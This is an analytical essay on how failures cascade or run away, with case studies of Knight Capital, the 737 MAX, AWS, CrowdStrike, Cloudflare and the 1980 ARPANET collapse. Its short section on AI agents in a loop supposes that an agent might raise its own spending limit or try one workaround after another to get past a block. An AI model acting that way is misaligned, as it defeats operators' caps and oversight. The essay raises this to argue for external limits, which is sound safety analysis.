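Ren and Dobson warn that the "parent" outages in their model need not have caused the "children", and there are several signs that some outages shared a common cause instead. In their data, a fault at a junction sometimes shut off every connected line at once. An earthquake produced one of the largest fast patterns in the Pacific Northwest. The longest cascade in the 2010 study had 110 stages. If each outage led to 0.75 others on average, the chance of one outage keeping a chain going for another 100 stages would be less than one in a trillion. Something else probably kept that cascade going, most likely a long storm.

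In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) estimated that a cascade of grid outages had a 3.7% chance of lasting ten or more stages during storms and a 0.4% chance otherwise. Storms may raise R by weakening the grid so that each outage is more likely to cause another. They may also bring down one line after another directly. The timing of the outages doesn't distinguish between these effects, so the measured ratios could overstate how much outages cause each other.

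A heavy tail in event sizes doesn't settle whether a failure will die out or spread either. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) found that event sizes in a local power network in the northeastern United States also follow an approximate power law. Trees or weather were the main recorded cause of just over half of the large events. The fitted curve, extended without limit, would allow events of any size, but an event can't take out more lines than the network has. The largest event had 1,540 outages, and Ahmad and Dobson estimate that a blackout of the whole system would involve about 5,000.

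### Local harm and systemic harm

For some activities, society can't wait for measurements like these, because it might not survive the first large event. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a rule for such cases. The rule depends on whether the harm would stay local or spread through a connected system, and on whether its size follows a thin-tailed or fat-tailed distribution. Thin-tailed quantities are like human body weight, where no individual makes much difference to the total, while fat-tailed ones are like wealth, where one person can own more than billions of others. If the harm is both systemic and fat-tailed, the rule would forbid the activity unless its proponents could show with near certainty that it was safe. For anything else, the paper recommends ordinary risk management.

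They justify this strictness by arguing that small risks of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover, accumulate when repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but taking it 10,000 times brings the chance of ruin to about 63%, and taking it indefinitely makes ruin practically certain.

They mainly compare nuclear power with genetically modified crops. A nuclear accident can do enormous damage, but they consider it local as long as the world doesn't use too much nuclear power, so a society can weigh the costs and benefits. They put modified crops in the forbidden category because the plants can cross-breed with wild ones, and nobody could then reverse the change. They add that modified corn is in a large share of processed food.

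Cross-breeding is a form of propagation, so R applies to it. The corn is a potential common cause, since an undetected toxin would reach everyone who ate it without passing from one person to the next. Both risks are systemic in Taleb's sense, but they need different remedies. Keeping modified plants away from their wild relatives would not protect people from a toxin in the corn.

Critics have tended to accept the distinction but object to how Taleb and colleagues use it. *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, from the Genetic Literacy Project, argues that their general reasoning makes sense but their paper offers no real evidence that modified crops could cause anything like human extinction. Another article from the same outlet, *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), denies that "GMO" is a meaningful category of risk.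 If so, whether a modified crop will spread has to be assessed separately for each modification.

The argument about ruin also assumes that the risk is the same every time. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, and the first risk were 1 in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000. Many activities become safer, but few do so this quickly.

The branching model suggests a further objection, that the ability to reproduce isn't enough to make something spread. A crop that depends on weeding and fertiliser may leave fewer than one surviving descendant per plant outside the field, in which case it will die out in the wild however many farmers grow it. But a gene that protects a weed against a common herbicide could have an R well above 1 wherever farmers spray it.

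## Automated processes that run until a person stops them

A runaway process has a reproduction number of zero, but it can do a lot of harm without spreading. The usual cause is a loop with a missing or broken stop condition. For example, a program meant to buy shares until it has 100 can keep buying if it no longer tracks how many it has.

If the loop does harm at a steady rate r, and people need a time T to stop it, then

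damage = r × T,

up to a ceiling set by what the process can reach. Each extra hour of delay costs the same as the one before. With a worm that doubles every few minutes, the latest hour costs far more than all the earlier ones together, so a runaway process is easier to live with. But r can be very high when a computer does the work, and T includes the time people need to notice the trouble, find its source and agree on what to do.

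### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

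Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. After that, if Power Peg ran, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

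In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

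Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute of trading.

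Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The repair increased r in the formula because those servers still held Power Peg, and the next orders to reach them triggered it there too.

Knight could have stopped the failure before it lost any money. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

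Knight also had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The position grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic block would have taken effect after about one second. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, so it was a poor basis for a quick decision. According to the SEC, Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

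Knight had some warning from a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether others could send bad orders. Regulators had already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under that rule.

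The damage was limited because Power Peg could act only on orders that carried the flag, and the botched installation involved eight servers at one firm, unlike the faulty updates that software vendors send to millions of machines. The trading still disturbed the market, moving the price by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made over half of the trades, and other investors got worse or better prices as a result. But the $460 million loss was Knight's own, and it brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The episode ended when Knight stopped sending the orders rather than through any automatic barrier.

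### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly undid its pilots' corrections, whereas Power Peg did not reverse anything Knight's staff did. The 737 MAX software contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS took this angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

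Pilots could tilt the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch also reset MCAS, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022). If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so several commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column.

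Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees off from the right one, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the crash, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes while the captain was flying, after the crew had retracted the flaps for the second time. Each time, the crew trimmed the nose back up. The recorded trim setting, where a lower number means more nose-down, stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units.

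The captain then handed over to the first officer without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant trimming. Over the next four activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The trim setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in under 50 seconds. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with more than 90 pounds of force, and the aircraft was losing over 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

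The simple formula needs a change here because the outcome depended on the harm left over after each correction. The captain kept that harm close to zero for five minutes. But the crew had to cancel almost every activation in full, and less than a minute of incomplete corrections was enough to lose the aircraft.

MCAS is a partial counterexample to Carlsmith's point that accidental damage stays passive. It was a feedback loop with no goal, yet it counteracted corrections, and KNKT describes the software as continuing to "work against" the pilots. But MCAS had only one response to one signal, and it kept giving that response when the aircraft was already diving.

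MCAS also could not try another way to push the nose down once pilots disconnected the motor it used, as a planner with that goal might have done. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated nose-down movements. After 12 activations, or about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. While working through a checklist, the captain switched the motor back on and the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

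That captain's logbook entry mentioned neither the nose-down movements nor the switches, so the next crew started without the information that would have helped them most. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, and the same sensor was setting off several other warnings at once. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had made that feature inactive whenever MCAS was operating. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, was concerned that the pilots' responses in both accidents did not match such assumptions.

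After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four successive activations caused by a faulty left sensor, after which the crew could no longer hold the nose up. Telling people how to stop a process is a weak form of containment if they have only minutes to recognise it while alarms are sounding.

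A bad sensor on one aircraft did not affect the sensors on others, so each loop could destroy only the aircraft it was on. The FAA also limited the damage by grounding the fleet three days after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to AIAA's *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA* (2020). Without it, more crashes would have been likely, since every MAX had the same design and sensors do fail.

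The redesigned MCAS relies much less on pilots. It compares the two sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which guards against false triggers. To break the loop, it can activate only once while the angle stays high, and the trim switch no longer resets it. The software also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control through the column, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail.

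### Overloads that outlast their cause

The faulty sensor was still sending bad readings when Flight 610 crashed. In a *metastable failure*, by contrast, an overload keeps itself going after the event that set it off has passed. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term for this class of computer failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on years of running large systems. Their examples were simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

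Retries are a simple example. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. A program that gets no answer in time resends its request up to twice. If a brief fault slows the service until nearly all requests time out, each one is sent three times, and the service receives about 210 a second. It then spends much of its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so new requests time out too.

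Engineers then find the fault and repair it. The service can again handle 100 requests a second, but it is still receiving 210, and the timeouts continue. If L is the normal load, C is the capacity and each request goes out a times during the overload, the failure can sustain itself whenever

a × L > C.

With three attempts per request, the service is certain to recover by itself only if the normal load is below about 33 requests a second. Before the fault, it was working well at 70 requests a second, but it was already at risk of not recovering from one.

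*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) uses Bronson's terms for these conditions. A system is *stable* if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and *vulnerable* if it can handle its load only while no such overload occurs. The paper adds that vulnerability is a matter of degree, since a system may withstand a short or mild disturbance but not a longer one.

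Operators run vulnerable systems on purpose because it is much cheaper. In one of Huang's examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache, a store of recent answers, handling 90% of the traffic, the same database can support 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. It may then answer too slowly to refill the cache, in which case restarting the cache does not end the outage.

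Calling the trigger the root cause can be misleading, because many different events could have started the overload, including a software bug, a power cut or a celebrity's popular post, and fixing one of them leaves the loop in place for another to set off. To end the failure, engineers usually have to reduce the load until the system can catch up, which may mean turning away some users who could otherwise have got through.

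Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though a few are only probable because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers directly cut the load in over 55% of cases. Many of the outages lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures.

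These figures are weak evidence of how common such failures are overall, because companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages and the researchers were looking for signs of a self-sustaining loop. They are better evidence of how the failures behave. The paper also describes a case at Twitter in which the loop involved no extra requests. Heavy traffic made the computers spend more time clearing unused data from memory, which left them less time to deal with the traffic.

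Marc Brooker (2021) welcomes Bronson's paper in a blog post but thinks it overstates how new the idea is, since control engineers, hospital planners and others have long known about similar problems. His criticism seems fair, and the examples from other fields suggest that the pattern does not depend on anything peculiar to computers.

A vulnerable system can look healthy, so it helps to identify the vulnerability before something triggers a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and a simplified imitation of the service to predict when the service would be at risk. The paper demonstrates this on a simple example, whereas a large cloud provider has many services that depend on each other.

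### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the outage, which shows that the effects of a fault can last long after it is repaired.

The trigger was a clash between two copies of a program that updates internet address records. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, this left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, with no address in the region. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers did it by hand, finishing by 2:25 a.m.

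By then a second problem had built up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 can start new servers only on physical machines for which it holds a current lease, and a management program renews each lease by checking in with the machine every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for more than two and a half hours. When the database came back, the program tried to set up new leases across the whole region. It had so many to set up that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

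AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the trigger had gone and repeated attempts were sustaining the overload. The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies that did not work. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the computers running the program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

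The recovery then caused further problems. New servers started without working connections because of a backlog of network settings. Some of these servers joined the system that checks whether load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, are healthy. Their checks failed even when the equipment was fine, so the system took healthy equipment out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes took it out again. This switching overloaded and slowed the checking system, which then automatically removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal.

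EC2 was working normally again by 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original fault was repaired, although the database had been unreachable for less than three hours. Metastable failure accounted for only part of the 11 hours. Some of the time was spent clearing an ordinary backlog, and for part of it engineers were deliberately holding back requests.

Barriers that AWS had already put in place limited the damage. Servers that were running when the trouble began kept running, because only new launches and changes to existing servers needed a lease. Most of the effects stayed in one region, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions were not completely separate. A defect made Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, rely on a system in Virginia, so for a time some Redshift customers could not use their usual credentials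 anywhere in the world.

AWS turned off the faulty address automation worldwide pending a fix. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to slow incoming work in one of its EC2 systems when the queue gets long. Those limits would help against triggers that nobody has thought of yet, which the fix to the address software would not.

### AI agents in a loop

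An agent built on a language model runs in a loop. The model generates a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model generates the next command from the longer text. The loop normally ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished, so stopping depends on the same component that may be making the mistake.

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old files until a disk is at least 20% empty, but the report the agent uses to check free space has stopped updating. The agent deletes some files, reads that the disk is still full and deletes more. This failure combines Power Peg's lost count with the bad sensor on Flight 610. A more capable model might not do better unless it checked whether the report was accurate.

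The damage depends on what the agent is repeating. If each step costs 50 cents in computing fees and the agent takes ten steps a minute, a loop that nobody notices for a 60-hour weekend costs $18,000. A cap of 200 steps would limit the bill to $100. If the agent is deleting files, the worst loss might come in the first minute, before any reasonable cap on steps takes effect. The useful protections in that case are limits on what the agent has permission to delete and backups that it cannot touch.

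Such a cap has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit its own configuration, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, might raise its spending limit if the limit keeps it from finishing.

An agent also differs from MCAS in how it responds to being blocked. MCAS could act in only one way, and pilots could stop it with two switches. When a computer rejects an agent's command, the rejection becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next command, which may well be a different one with the same effect. An agent that at first only repeats a mistake could therefore start trying one way after another to get around the block, even if its only instruction is to tidy up a disk.

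## Faulty updates sent through trusted channels

Knight Capital's botched installation involved eight servers. A software supplier can send a similar mistake to millions of computers in an hour. The barriers around those computers will not stop it, because the computers' owners have set them to let the supplier's updates through.

Update channels bypass containment for four reasons. They are authorised, so firewalls and signature checks that block files from unknown sources let through a faulty file from the real supplier. They are automatic, so nobody at the receiving end examines a file before it takes effect. They are privileged, because security software needs more access to a computer than a word processor does. And they are often global, so every customer gets the same file at about the same time.

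Each of these has a good purpose. A security company that waited for every customer to approve a new file would leave customers open to new attacks while it waited. But the combination undermines the premise that barriers hold unless something finds a gap in them, because administrators let every update through, including faulty ones.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that organisations use to detect attacks on their computers. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can watch what other programs do. An error in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

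CrowdStrike releases new versions of the Falcon sensor, each of which goes through a Microsoft certification program. Between versions, it sends out *channel files*, which contain new patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these patterns are configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification tests used whichever channel files were current at the time, so they could not catch a problem in a later one.

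The fault began in February 2024, when a new sensor version added a way to detect attacks that abuse the messages programs on the same computer send each other. The file that defined the detection patterns gave each one 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because the 21st field of every pattern held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

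On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a new version of Channel File 291 with two more patterns, one of which had a real criterion in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported a message between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. This out-of-bounds read crashed Windows.

Several checks could have caught this. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases, but all of them used the wildcard. A stress test passed for much the same reason, and the first few patterns sent to customers worked for that reason too. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared the new file with the definition, but the definition also had 21 fields. Nothing compared the definition with the sensor's code, and the sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

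Several checks protect much better than one only if they fail independently. CrowdStrike's checks failed together because the same wildcard hid the fault from the automated tests, the stress test and the early releases, so passing all three was hardly better evidence than passing one.

According to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned account of the outage, the computers began crashing at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that had already crashed did so again each time they restarted, usually before they could download the correction, because the sensor loads early when Windows starts. Someone had to start each one in a limited "safe mode", delete the bad file and restart it. Many also needed a recovery key because their disks were encrypted.

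The bad file was available for little more than an hour. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. The repairs went on for days. If each one took a technician 15 minutes, together they would have taken more than 2 million hours. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online, which is within normal weekly variation.

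A failure in so few computers had wide effects because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. Parametrix, which models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million. Parametrix's modeled figure excludes smaller companies and most of the world outside the United States, so the full cost was probably higher.

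CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list. The company now tests each field with a real criterion and every new pattern before release, instead of relying on tests of the first one. It also releases patterns in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

In 2025 Microsoft introduced a feature for Windows computers that cannot start, which lets them connect to the internet from a recovery mode and download a fix. Microsoft has also started to let security companies build products that run outside the kernel, and it requires companies in its antivirus partner program to release updates gradually. With automatic recovery, a repeat of the July 2024 outage might crash as many computers but disable them for much less time.

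### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a list of *features*, the request traits it uses to make this estimate. A database query regenerates the list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its entire network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

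According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, engineers changed the permissions on the database at 11:05 UTC. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so under the new permissions it returned many features more than once. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the duplicates took it past 200, the most the program reading it could accept. On the newer version of Cloudflare's software, the program crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked people.

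The model had not malfunctioned. The limit of 200 was a sensible precaution to stop the program from using too much memory, but the program wasn't set up to keep using the previous list when a new one was too long. A barrier can itself cause a failure if it responds to a problem by shutting everything down.

The engineers took longer to find the fault than to fix it. They were updating the database a section at a time, so at first some copies of the list were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well. The team was not confident that the list was the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. The engineers then restored an old copy, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

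The main difference from CrowdStrike was that Cloudflare's servers were still running and under its control, so one good file could repair the whole network. A smaller overload outlasted the main fault. A backlog of login attempts, along with retries, slowed Cloudflare's control panel until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates itself as carefully as it checks data from users. That is a good rule for any trusted channel, because a file from a trusted source can still contain errors. The new checks came too late to prevent another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and one of their changes went out worldwide within seconds. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected more than a quarter of Cloudflare's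 web traffic. Later that month, Cloudflare announced a plan to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had computer failures within a week in mid-November 2026. The first, on 12 November, was in Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 365Fanatic's summary of Microsoft's final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the number of users at 450 million, although some could still get in at times.

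Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on its gateway servers, which pass requests on to mailboxes. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. The load rose on 12 November because planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft's systems would normally have coped with all three together. Once servers began to fail, their traffic moved automatically to others.

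The Outlook outage combined a faulty update with a cascade. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary review attributed the outage to a gateway fix that had caused no visible trouble for more than three months after its rollout began. The fix put the same weakness on many servers, and the shifting traffic then let one server's failure contribute to the next.

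The other failures began on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departing flights nationwide. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts on 16 November, which the bank blamed on an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, report that Apple's App Store and music service went down on 17 November after an internal update. NSANet, the National Security Agency's network for classified information, was offline the same day. Three days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reported that it seemed to be working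 again.

None of the organisations blamed an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (quoted in Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The cybersecurity scholar Adam Segal agrees that the public evidence points to unconnected causes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*.

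### Did AI force hurried patches?

Pressure to fix security flaws quickly could be behind outages that have separate technical causes. AI models now find flaws much faster than people did, and attackers can use similar models, so organisations have more flaws to fix and less time to fix them. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

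The link is strongest for the NSA outage. The NSA mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance", but CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton and several other sources connected the outage to fixes for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Combs (2026) reports in *PHP problems* that OpenAI says it helped researchers find the PHP flaw. So AI probably played a part in the chain of events, though nobody has shown publicly that the work would have gone better at a slower pace.

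The evidence on the banks is more indirect. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA, in private conversations with members of Congress, had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation in public (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Their explanation is compatible with Chase's software bug, since a fix can introduce a bug. But it is also convenient for the banks, because urgent security work sounds better than poor testing.

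The only public explanation for the Apple incident is that an internal update went wrong. Microsoft's incident has a published cause, a defect that had been in place for months, and no public information links it to a hurried response to an AI discovery.

The cluster of outages is weak evidence of a new problem. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer Walker interviewed, thinks the outages had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades.

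More patching should mean more accidents unless testing keeps up. Suppose one fix in 10,000 breaks something important. A batch of 170 fixes would then have a 1.7% chance of breaking something important, and a batch of 1,400 would have a 13% chance. If hurried testing doubled the error rate, the larger batch's chance would rise to 24%. AI-driven discovery of flaws would be a common cause in a loose sense, because it would raise the chance of failure at many organisations without making them all fail on the same day.

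Faulty patches also make it harder to separate accidents from attacks. A faulty patch has no goal, but administrators may rush to install it because they expect an intelligent opponent to exploit the flaw it is meant to fix. The opponent can therefore make accidents more likely without touching the system.

One remedy is to rely less on fast patching. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how quickly it is patched. For example, a flaw in a server with no access to customer records is less urgent than the same flaw in a server with access. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, plans to ask companies to share more information about large patches before they take effect. Advance notice could help organisations that depend on the software prepare, but it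 could also help attackers if it revealed too much about the flaws. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini quotes, hopes that the number of new flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair their older software.

### How staged rollout limits the damage

In the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures, the fault spread in a single step, from the supplier to the machines that took its file. Crashed computers did not pass the file on, so the reproduction number was zero after that step. The supplier's market share limited how many machines could fail. How long they stayed down depended on how they were repaired. CrowdStrike's failure required visiting computers one by one, while Cloudflare's was fixed by replacing a file centrally.

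Splitting the market among several suppliers would reduce the worst case but not necessarily the average. Suppose ten suppliers each serve a tenth of all customers, and each makes a serious mistake as often as a single large supplier would. There would be ten times as many incidents, each a tenth of the size. The expected number of crashed computers would be the same, but an affected airline or hospital could turn to many more unaffected organisations for help.

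*Staged rollout* lowers the average number of machines that a faulty update crashes and makes the worst case less likely, though no smaller. The supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and waits to see whether they fail before sending it to more. Suppose a faulty update crashes every machine that installs it, and the supplier would otherwise send it to a million customers' machines at once, crashing them all. Now suppose the supplier pauses to check after reaching 1% of the machines and again after 10%, and has a 90% chance of noticing the fault at each check.

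| When the supplier notices | Probability | Machines crashed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first check | 0.90 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| At the second check | 0.09 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| After full release | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The average is 28,000 crashed machines, about 3% of the original number. If each machine takes 15 minutes to repair, the work falls from 250,000 hours to 7,000. A full-scale failure still happens once in 100 faulty updates, and these rare cases account for more than a third of the average damage.

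The table assumes the two checks are independent. If the second check always misses a fault that the first one missed, the chance of a full release rises to 10% and the average to 109,000 machines. CrowdStrike's tests had this weakness because the same wildcard hid the fault in all of them.

Staging works best when a fault has visible effects soon after release. The bad channel file crashed computers almost at once, so sending it to 1% of them and waiting an hour would very probably have exposed the problem. The underlying mismatch had gone unnoticed since February, and releasing that month's sensor in stages would not have revealed it. Microsoft's defect caused no visible harm for more than three months, and few suppliers would wait that long between stages. For slow faults like these, a fast way to undo the change matters more than staging.

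Delaying an update is also risky when it closes a security hole. EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026) reports that the PHP fixes were out by 21 October 2026 and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed both flaws as already under attack on 26 October. A one-day rollout would have finished well before that listing, while a two-week rollout would have left many machines exposed to known attacks. The Dutch cyber security centre was among the organisations that took websites offline while they dealt with the flaws. This made its site unavailable for a time, but meant the site could wait for a properly tested patch.

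## Failures that copy themselves from machine to machine

Some failures, unlike a faulty update, keep spreading from one machine to the next. Worms are designed to do this, but failures have also spread this way on networks where nobody had written a worm, most clearly in a case more than 45 years ago.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

For several hours on 27 October 1980, almost no nodes could communicate reliably with each other on the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traces the collapse to a routine status message whose sequence number a faulty machine had probably corrupted twice.

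Each node broadcast a status message at least once a minute so that the others could choose good routes. When a node received one, it compared the message's number with that of the last message it had accepted from the same sender. If the new message was later, the node stored it and sent copies to all its neighbours; otherwise, it discarded the message. A message normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second and then stopped spreading, because every node already had it.

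The numbers ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A message counted as later than another if its number was up to 32 steps ahead, or half the cycle. This worked as long as the messages in circulation had numbers close together. The numbers would normally be close because a node could send at most 12 messages a minute, so it needed more than five minutes to use all 64.

Then a faulty machine had to resend message 44 from node 50. It rebuilt the message from its memory, which was losing bits. In binary, 44 is 101100. If one of the 1s is lost, this can become 101000, which is 40, and the loss of another can make it 001000, which is 8. The network now had three copies of the same message, and each counted as later than one of the others:

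- 40 is 32 steps ahead of 8.
- 44 is 4 steps ahead of 40.
- 8 is 28 steps ahead of 44, because the count restarts after 63.

Each node accepted 8, then 40, then 44, then 8 again, and sent each one to all its neighbours. This took up most of the nodes' processing time and memory. They could no longer handle the short signals that neighbours exchanged to check the line between them, so they treated working lines as dead.

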